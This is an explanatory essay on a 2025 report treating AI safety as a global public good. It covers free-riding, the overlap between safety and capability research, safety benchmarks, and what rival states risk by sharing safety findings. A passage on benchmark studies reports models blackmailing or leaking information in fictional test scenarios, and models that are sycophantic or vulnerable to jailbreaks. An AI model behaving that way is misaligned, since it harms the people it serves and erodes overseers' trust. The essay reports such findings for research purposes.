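# AI Safety as a Global Public Good: Tensions and Research Questions in the 2025 Report by Siegel, Blomquist and Colleagues

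## What does the report argue, and why does it expect too little spending on safety?

In economics, a public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others (non-rivalrous) and that nobody can be stopped from using (non-excludable). A global public good is one whose benefits reach people worldwide. A stable climate is the usual example, since it benefits every country, even those that did nothing to maintain it. AI safety, meaning the measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, looks similar in some respects. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked how far the similarity goes.

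The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, released the report on 11 March 2025. Its partners were Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The two lead authors, Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, contributed equally and randomized the order of their names. They had 14 co-authors, and the report states that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. The authors recommend no particular policy and end with a list of research questions.

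They sort goods by the two properties above. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good because its owner can keep others out and every barrel used is gone. Academic journals are a club good because a publisher can shut out non-subscribers, even though one more reader takes nothing from the rest. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because anyone can fish them, but each catch leaves fewer fish for others. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can be shut out of it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

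AI safety does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Blomquist and colleagues separate the core good, safe AI systems, from the tools that provide it, such as tests, standards and expertise. Everyone can benefit from safe AI systems at once, but a company can keep a test secret, and an engineer who works for one laboratory is not available to another. The core good may therefore be public even if some of the tools are not.

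The executive summary lists three challenges. Broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and states, safety work overlaps with work on capabilities (what AI systems can do), and safety requirements should not hold back poorer countries' development. The summary has no separate headings for free-riding and national security, but the authors discuss both in the body of the report.

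### Free-riding

A company that makes its AI systems safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people and firms that paid nothing. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect free-riding, which means benefiting from a good that others pay for without contributing. Companies, states and research institutions may all invest too little because each hopes to benefit from what the others spend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the free rider's reasoning, which is that one more contribution will not make an inadequate supply of the good adequate, and none is needed if the supply is already adequate.

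In an invented example, each of four states can pay 10 for one piece of safety work, and each piece is worth 4 to every state, whether or not it paid. One piece costs 10 and is worth 16 to the group, so it is worth having. The table shows one state's net gain.

| Number of other states that pay | Net gain if this state pays | Net gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
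| 3 | 6 | 12 |

A state that pays alone loses 6, while if all four pay, each gains 6. But in every row a state is 6 better off keeping its money, so a state that considers only its own interest never pays. All four reason the same way, so none pays and none gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever work costs more than it is worth to the payer but less than it is worth to the group. Blomquist and colleagues use the same term for rivalry between states, where a government may also fear that its competitors will spend the money on offensive AI instead.

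The result changes if one state has much more at stake. Suppose each piece of work is worth 12 to one large state and still 4 to each of the others. The large state can pay 10 for a piece of work and come out 2 ahead, even if no other state contributes. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that privileged groups still tend to buy too little of the good and that the largest member carries a disproportionate share of the burden. The example shows both effects. The small states decline to buy three pieces of work that would each have cost 10 and brought the group 24. The large state gains 2, while each small state gains 4 for doing nothing.

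Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers could fill the large state's role. A great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit, keep its technological lead, and still make everyone else safer. They add that great powers acting separately may also provoke a race with each other, which would undo some of the gain. Whether a state fills this role depends on how much it thinks it could lose. However rich it is, a government has reason to fund safety work alone if it expects a serious AI accident to harm it as much as a war would, but not if it expects only minor nuisances.

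### Three ways of providing a good

So far every payment has added to a total, but many goods do not work like that. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways of providing a good: aggregate effort, where contributions add up; weakest link, where the least careful participant decides the outcome; and single best shot, where one success is enough for everybody. They match each to a part of AI safety but do not work out how the incentive to free-ride differs between them. The economist Hal Varian did this for computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, where he compared the three to a city's defenses. Safety may depend on the combined work of everyone who builds the wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or on the height of the highest of several walls.

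The table shows the aggregate effort case. Blomquist and colleagues cite shared standards for safety assessment, which need wide participation because developers may otherwise move to places with looser rules. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Adding members makes the shortfall worse. If all members are alike, total effort stays the same while the amount that would be best for the group rises.

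The temptation to free-ride can disappear when safety depends on the weakest link. Suppose that unsafe AI built in any one country endangers the rest, so the four states are protected only if all of them pay. If all pay, each receives 16, spends 10 and gains 6, as before. But a state that drops out now loses its own protection too and ends up with 0, so it is better off paying as long as the others do. States may still fail to pay if they don't trust each other, because a state that pays while another does not loses its 10. Everyone paying and nobody paying are both stable outcomes, and the problem is how to coordinate on the better one.

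Experiments suggest that this is hard even when everyone prefers the same outcome. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, discuss a laboratory game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and the lowest number in the group limits what everyone earns. A player who picks 7 earns 130 if all the others do the same, but 10 if anyone picks 1. Picking 1 earns a guaranteed 70. Over repeated rounds, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest choice soon came close to 1.

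Caparrós and Finus attribute the collapse to mistakes. If every player has some chance of making one, choosing a high number is a gamble that nobody will, and the odds get worse with each additional player. On this account, a handful of frontier developers should coordinate more easily than a large number of states. That is somewhat reassuring for AI safety, at least while few developers are able to cause serious harm.

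Coordination is also not enough when states want different levels of safety. In Varian's weakest-link model, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. A country that expects little benefit from AI safety, or finds it expensive, may do much less than the others would like, and the others cannot make up the difference by spending more on their own systems. Caparrós and Finus conclude that the best outcome then requires transfers from the countries that want more protection to help the rest provide it.

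Free-riding takes another form when safety depends on a single best shot. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advances in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified, might fit this case, because a method that one group discovers could serve everyone. Suppose one payment of 10 buys such an advance and a second payment adds nothing. If the advance is worth 4 to each of the four states, none of them pays, although the group would gain 6. If it is worth 12 to two of them, either would pay if it had to, but each would rather leave it to the other. They may both wait, or they may both pay and waste one of the payments. The group needs to agree on who does the work, ideally whoever can do it most cheaply.

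### Who is responsible, and who will invest?

Blomquist and colleagues have two further worries about the effect of calling AI safety a global public good. The first is that if everyone shares the duty, no one in particular may take responsibility for it. People now often treat AI safety as the responsibility of the leading developers and states, which the authors consider reasonable, and the label could weaken that accountability. They suggest building up from national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear safety, aviation and food safety, so that it stays clear who has to do what.

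This is a reasonable worry about politics, but the economics of public goods does not imply that everyone is equally responsible. In Varian's model of aggregate effort, the best rule is to fine the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses from a failure. For a weakest link, Varian recommends a standard of care, with any party that falls below it paying damages. Under either rule, specific parties are liable for a failure. For many risks from advanced AI, the party that can prevent harm most cheaply is probably the model's developer, so one can call safety a public good and still hold developers to account.

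The other worry is about private investment. If governments and the public expect companies to share their safety advances, a company pays to develop work that its competitors also get to use. Blomquist and colleagues think this could worsen free-riding and make it harder to justify concentrated safety efforts at leading research institutions. They give no evidence on how large the effect would be, and it presumably varies. A company may share a test that costs little and improves its reputation, but withhold a method that took years to develop.

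There is a more general reason to expect too little of the second kind of work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has fixed, upfront costs, while its findings also benefit others. The paper also proposes an arrangement that doesn't require any single company to go first. If AI firms had to insure themselves through a mutual insurer, they would in effect pay for safety research jointly, and no member could leave the others to fund it.

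### Do companies really underinvest?

The argument so far is theoretical, as is most of the later support for it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) comes closest to the original claim. It treats robustness as a public good that benefits many parties, while the costs fall on the firms that slow development, narrow what they deploy or pay for standby capacity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts, also gives reasons to expect underinvestment in safety. In a passage on market failures, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of those harms fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social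 harm. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. It is also unclear how well existing liability law can handle harms that involve a model developer, an application builder and a user.

Strictly speaking, much of this is not free-riding. The company behind an image generator neglects safeguards because somebody else suffers the harm, not because its competitors' safeguards protect it. This affects the remedy, because liability could make the company pay for the harm it causes, whereas free-riding on research calls for some way of sharing the cost. So Bengio and colleagues support the conclusion that companies may spend too little, but only partly for the reason that Blomquist and colleagues emphasize. The passage contains no estimate of the shortfall. The two reports are also not fully independent,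 since Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer helped write both.

A more precise test, and a less one-sided result, comes from Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a mathematical model of an AI supply chain. One upstream provider supplies a language model to several competing downstream firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. The game has four steps:

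1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more training data.
2. It bargains with each firm over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Accidents cost the downstream firms money through lost reputation or fines. The provider suffers no such losses in the basic model. It benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model.

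Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's reward for lowering its costs is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the industry's reward. Here m is the number of firms, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. With four firms and a γ of 0.5, the firm's reward is twice the industry's.

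This does not show that the firms invest enough, because industry profit ignores customers. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would be best for firms and consumers together, and the firms are sure to reach that level only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. With four firms and a γ of 0.5, the sum is 1.25, and they fall short. This measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy handles in a separate extension.

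The upstream provider, by contrast, may underinvest even by the standard of industry profit. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that value in fees. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but they don't because each bargains separately. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, and it is the part of the model that most resembles the four-state example. If the firms do no safety training of their own and compete fiercely, however, the provider can invest more than is best for industry profit. The companies that build frontier models are upstream providers, so any shortfall would occur at the companies whose safety spending matters most to Blomquist and colleagues.

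Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, whose frequency falls predictably as developers add training data. Firms have an incentive to prevent these errors because the errors hurt their own business. A travel agency with an unreliable chatbot, for example, loses bookings. The model excludes catastrophic risks. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers, and the damage could far exceed what the developer could pay.

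## Can safety research be separated from capability research?

Safety research may be hard to separate from capability research because it can also make AI systems more capable, and because some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work. Blomquist and colleagues call this problem the safety-capability paradox. It complicates the free-riding argument, which assumes that a company or state can pay for safety work separately.

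Training on human feedback is the usual example of safety work that improves capabilities. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. People tend to prefer answers that are polite and harmless, but also answers that are correct and do what they asked, so the training rewards all of these qualities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Safetywashing* that a system that fits human preferences better may avoid hazardous behavior but may also be far more capable, because people like intelligent assistants.

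Formal verification of software is one safety measure that needs advanced capabilities. The proofs used to take experts years, which ruled the method out for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the firm Theorem. The guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points used for testing, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modeled computing environment. They also concern ordinary programs, not the behavior of an AI model.

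The ability to analyze code this closely can also be used for attacks. Anthropic notes that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and Claude found some that had gone unnoticed for years. But the developer can publish a proof without publishing the model that wrote it, and other people can check the proof. A safety measure can therefore sometimes be shared even if producing it required an advanced model.

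### The report's two lists

Blomquist and colleagues list some safety work they think is clearly separate from capabilities research and some they think is closely tied to it.

| Separable | Entangled |
|---|---|
| Monitoring tools that detect harmful content or discrimination | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
| Testing protocols and evaluation frameworks | Evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
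| Incident response protocols and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that also raise performance |
| Transparency tools for auditing and explaining AI behavior | Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot fully judge) |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Some of these entries are easy to accept, since incident response plans and off switches don't make a model more capable. But evaluation frameworks appear in both columns, and the authors are inconsistent about interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. They use it as their example of research that could improve oversight and also enable riskier applications. Yet they list tools for explaining AI behavior as separable, and they conclude that interpretability tools and oversight mechanisms are among the work that can be credibly separated.

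The lists make more sense as descriptions of individual pieces of work than of whole fields. For example, a fixed set of questions about dangerous chemistry and a test in which one AI model looks for subtle sabotage in another's code are both evaluations, but only the second needs a highly capable model. Similarly, one interpretability researcher might build a detector for deceptive answers, which would be of little use to someone who only wanted a stronger model. Another might discover why a model fails at long calculations, which would help its developer fix the problem.

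The entangled list also mixes work that needs capable models with work that makes models more capable. The difference matters for sharing, because publishing a test that only works with a strong model doesn't give anyone such a model, while publishing a method for making models more reliable may improve the systems of everyone who reads about it.

### Safety-washing

If the boundary is unclear, a company can present an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety. Blomquist and colleagues warn that such safety-washing could undermine the credibility of treating AI safety as a public good. They cite Ren and colleagues, who tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The models in that study are now far behind the frontier, so it is best read as history. The method has three steps:

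1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. A model's value on this component is its capabilities score. The component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
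3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculate how well the two rankings agree.

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between the two rankings. For n models with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

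Ren and colleagues state these correlations as percentages. They also reversed some scores so that a higher number always means safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse on safety. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
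| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by an AI model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
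| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treat anything below 40% as low. The 67.5% is a slightly unfair comparison, because a combined score correlates better with the benchmarks it is built from than those benchmarks do with each other. A combined score that captures 70.8% of the variation in its benchmarks has a correlation of about 84% (the square root of 0.708) with a typical one. MT-Bench falls a little short of 84%, but it is still much closer to a capability test than to an independent measure of safety.

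Whether a safety property appears separate from capability can depend even on which measure of it is used. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because it also improves whenever a model gets more answers right. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A company that reported the Brier scores of successive models could seem to be making progress on calibration when the models had only learned more.

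### What the correlations do not show

A high correlation between safety and capabilities scores does not show that applying a particular safety method to a particular model raises its capabilities. The models in the sample differ in size, training data and developer, and larger models do better on most tests. MT-Bench scores had a 79.8% correlation with the amount of computation used in training, about the same as with the capabilities score. A company could therefore probably improve its MT-Bench result by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work, which is a good reason to worry about safety-washing.

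Ren and colleagues found correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% between models' general capabilities and their scores on two datasets that researchers use in scalable oversight experiments. One dataset contains graduate-level science questions and the other tests understanding of long passages, so more capable models would be expected to score higher. An oversight experiment might instead test whether a non-expert can use a model's help to find the right answer. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that scalable oversight research is entangled with capabilities.

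A better test compares the same model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as a model's performance on general tests before safety training minus its performance afterwards. A positive tax means safety training made the model less capable. The tax would be negative if the training improved capabilities, as the paradox suggests it might.

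Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can hold the model constant, but they doubt that a norm of doing so would prevent safety-washing, because later researchers can ignore it. They prefer benchmarks that don't reward capability. Such benchmarks make sense for judging companies' claims, but they don't replace a before-and-after comparison for judging a method.

### Later benchmark studies

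Later evidence partly supports the link between safety benchmarks and capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, although the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The main exceptions were tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

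Desai and colleagues are less reassuring about bias than Ren and colleagues, who found most of their bias benchmarks fairly independent of capability. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question describes two people and asks which is strong, when the text doesn't say. A model may answer wrongly because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't show which. They also found that a test's format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI model, was a better predictor than its subject of which benchmarks agreed. Some of the apparent overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers score the tests.

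The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between the share of safe records a model judged correctly and its score on a general knowledge test was 0.85 among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so their individual figures could also be quite different in another sample.

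Negative correlations are no more stable. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) cite what they call preliminary evidence from several benchmark developers that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. Wang and colleagues initially saw a similar pattern in fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and good behavior was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, but these estimates are too uncertain to show whether the relationship really changed.

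Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety, partly according to which company built them. This suggests, but does not prove, that developers' choices can affect how safe a model is at a given level of capability.

### Does safety training make models more capable?

Comparisons of models before and after safety training more often find a loss of general ability than a gain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. In another experiment, researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*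 (2025) attributes such losses to how safety training changes a model's parameters, and proposes a way to keep those changes from disturbing its general abilities.

Safety training does not always make a model less capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text to a model's early training data to make it better behaved, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports that its safety training raised accuracy on a set of school math problems by 4.09% over the original model. An established training method reached almost the same score with eight times as many steps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

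These results are evidence against the idea that safety training generally makes models more capable, at least as tests measure capability, but they don't fully refute the human feedback example. A model may score a few points lower on a translation test and still become much more useful because it now does what people ask. That can attract customers and bring in money for a larger model, an effect that wouldn't show up in a comparison of test scores before and after training.

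The evidence on interpretability is even thinner. Blomquist and colleagues give no example of an interpretability finding that made a model more capable, and Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. One could test the claim directly by giving a finding to engineers who only want a stronger model and checking whether it helps them build one.

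## What does a state risk by sharing safety findings with a rival?

A state that shares a safety finding may help a rival build stronger AI systems as well as safer ones. Blomquist and colleagues expect major AI powers to withhold safety advances that seem to give them a strategic advantage, even if sharing would make everyone safer. Sharing looks especially risky to a government that worries more about its competitors' AI capabilities than about accidents.

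Withholding a finding is different from free-riding, because the state is willing to pay for the work but doesn't want its rival to use the result. An international fund that covered research costs could reduce free-riding, but it would not give a state a reason to share a finding it wants to keep secret. A state may even be more willing to pay for safety work if it can keep the findings, and any advantage from them, to itself.

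Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues give the fear that rivals will spend on offensive AI as a reason not to invest in safety. The same fear could discourage sharing, because a rival that receives a finished safety method no longer has to develop its own and could spend the savings on weapons.

Blomquist and colleagues think that presenting AI safety as a matter of national security can attract attention and government money, but that it may also narrow the risks governments consider and make international cooperation harder. A defense ministry, for instance, would probably fund work on cyberattacks before work on biased hiring software, and it might classify the results. The framing could therefore ease the shortage of money while increasing secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues don't estimate the size of either effect.

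### When is sharing worthwhile?

In an invented example, a state has found a way to prevent some accidents in advanced AI systems. Accidents in a rival country could harm the state too, so sharing the method would lower its expected losses by 4 units. But the method would also make the rival's systems more capable, a loss of 5 units for the state. Sharing would leave the state worse off by 1 unit, so it withholds the method.

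Now suppose the state can leave out some of the technical details. The rival then prevents fewer accidents, so the benefit to the state falls to 3. The harm to the state falls by more, to 2, which makes sharing worthwhile.

| What the state does | Benefit from fewer accidents | Cost of a more capable rival | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares all of it | 4 | 5 | −1 |
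| Shares part of it | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Selective disclosure works in this example because the withheld details account for 3 of the 5 units of harm to the state but only 1 of the 4 units of benefit. If the same details made the rival's systems both safer and more capable, withholding half of them might halve both totals, leaving a benefit of 2 and a harm of 2.5. The state would still lose by sharing. Selective disclosure is therefore least useful for safety work that is closely tied to capabilities.

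The decision also depends on estimates that are hard to check. If officials estimate the harm from partial sharing at 4 instead of 2, they will withhold the method, even if that estimate is wrong.

The table leaves out what the rival gains. A rival that values the full method could offer one of its own safety findings in return, and both states could benefit if that finding were worth more than 1 to the first state. But each would have to trust the other to send something that works, and rivals may have little reason to trust each other.

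### Selective disclosure and trusted intermediaries

Blomquist and colleagues suggest selective disclosure and trusted intermediaries as ways to share safety advances without compromising security. They cover both in a single sentence, which leaves most practical questions open.

With selective disclosure, a state would share the principles and methods that others need for safety and protect the sensitive details. The report doesn't specify who would decide which details are sensitive, and a developer, a government and a foreign recipient could easily disagree. The recipient also needs a way to tell whether a partial method works and whether the sender has left out something essential. A rival with good engineers might work out the missing details for itself.

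States have previously agreed in advance on how much to reveal to one another. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country can inspect them before the flight. They also mention international standards for cryptography, where countries worked on common security frameworks but kept their implementations private.

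A trusted intermediary would handle information that the rivals don't want to show each other. For example, a neutral laboratory could run one state's confidential safety test on another state's model and report only whether the model passed. But Blomquist and colleagues don't specify who could play this role, what the intermediary could see, or whom it should tell if it found something dangerous. Holding both sides' secrets would also make the intermediary an obvious target for spies.

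Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries that develop advanced AI but stay out of the rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though they point out that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competing with one another. A neutral country may therefore have both sides' trust but lack the expertise to examine their best models.

Technology could reduce how much the two sides need to trust the intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. They also suggest that outsiders could check how well a company protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without having access to them, and they point to inspections of nuclear facilities as a precedent.

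### Which kinds of cooperation carry the least risk?

The risk depends on what the rivals work on together. Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, consider four dangers:

1. The work could advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including their harmful capabilities.
2. It could help a rival catch up with the leading state.
3. It could expose sensitive information about other technology. A joint study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, might require a country to describe the weaknesses of its own infrastructure.
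4. It could give a rival the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate these risks for four areas of technical work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or related resources, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. Evaluations test what a system can do and how safely it behaves.

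| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing sensitive information | Enabling harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

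Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what all the parties already know. Countries can agree on how to report an AI incident without showing each other their models. They may still try to shape an international standard to favor their own companies, and political pressure can make the standard less scientific.

Verification is also relatively safe, since it usually confirms an existing claim and does not improve the system. The parties can limit it to properties they all know about. But inspectors who visit a data center to count its chips might also learn about its security systems, and a state that helps design the checking method could insert a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

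Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster intended for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model, though if the cluster is shared, its other users have a better chance of noticing.

Sharing evaluations can show a rival how to get better performance from a model. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities try to get a model's best performance, and some of their techniques are useful outside the test. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to build a model with that ability to measure their progress. The risk is much lower for evaluations of things like bias or false statements.

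These ratings are the judgment of the authors, who did not count past leaks or test how much a rival would gain from a particular method. They also give no rule for telling a minimal risk from a moderate one. Some of the low ratings assume that the parties will avoid the dangerous parts of an area. For example, the authors rate verification a minimal risk for advancing the frontier because they think rivals can leave out the verification research that could reveal properties that improve a system.

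Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks of cooperation in each area but did not set out to compare the benefits, so their table helps estimate the risk in the invented example (the 5) but not the benefit (the 4). A state might reasonably accept a moderate risk from cooperating on evaluations if doing so prevented many more accidents than a shared protocol would. The Bucknall paper is also not fully independent support for Blomquist and colleagues, since Ben Harack, Scott Singer and Robert Trager worked on both.

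### The nuclear locks

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, citing research by Jeffrey Ding, write that this was possible because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

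The United States wanted Soviet weapons locked because an unauthorized launch could have hit it, so it had much to gain and little to lose from sharing. A lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI system more reliable may make it more useful to an army.

The closest equivalents in AI are measures that a state can explain without describing the model they protect, such as a procedure for shutting down a system that behaves unexpectedly. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could also share techniques that stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the techniques reveal nothing sensitive. That condition may be hard to meet if a technique changes how a developer trains its most advanced models. The locks are a single case, so they show that rivals can share safety technology under the right conditions but not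 how common those conditions are.

### What did states do in 2025 and 2026?

Researchers in rival countries have cooperated on AI more than their governments have. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

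The United States then became more skeptical of international agreements on AI. In February 2025, it and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit, in a remark aimed at China, that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes "never pays off in the long term", as quoted in Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

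A year later, the United States withheld its support from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although it had commented on earlier drafts. About 30 countries and international organizations backed the report, including China, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it, confirmed the US decision, but the reason is unclear.

The decision may be part of a wider US retreat from international cooperation, since the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Fear of giving secrets to a rival is not a convincing explanation, because the review summarizes research and recommends no particular policy, and Bucknall and colleagues place reviews of this kind under protocols, the area they consider safest for cooperation. If the wider retreat is the reason, making cooperation technically safer would not have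 been enough to win US support.

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The summit seems to have done more to prepare for talks on AI than to settle anything. According to a Fudan University analysis (2026), the meeting helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the new Board of Trade appeared to leave out AI, advanced chips and other sensitive subjects.

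On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement. The export controls applied to models, not safety findings, but they could still discourage sharing, because a company that has lost permission to offer a model may be wary of sending foreigners detailed test results from it.

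The two countries made more specific plans for cooperation when Xi visited Washington in September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

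This is close to the concern about strategic advantage that Blomquist and colleagues describe, but Trump was talking about restrictions on AI, not about sharing findings. Withholding is hard to observe because governments are unlikely to announce that they are keeping a safety finding secret.

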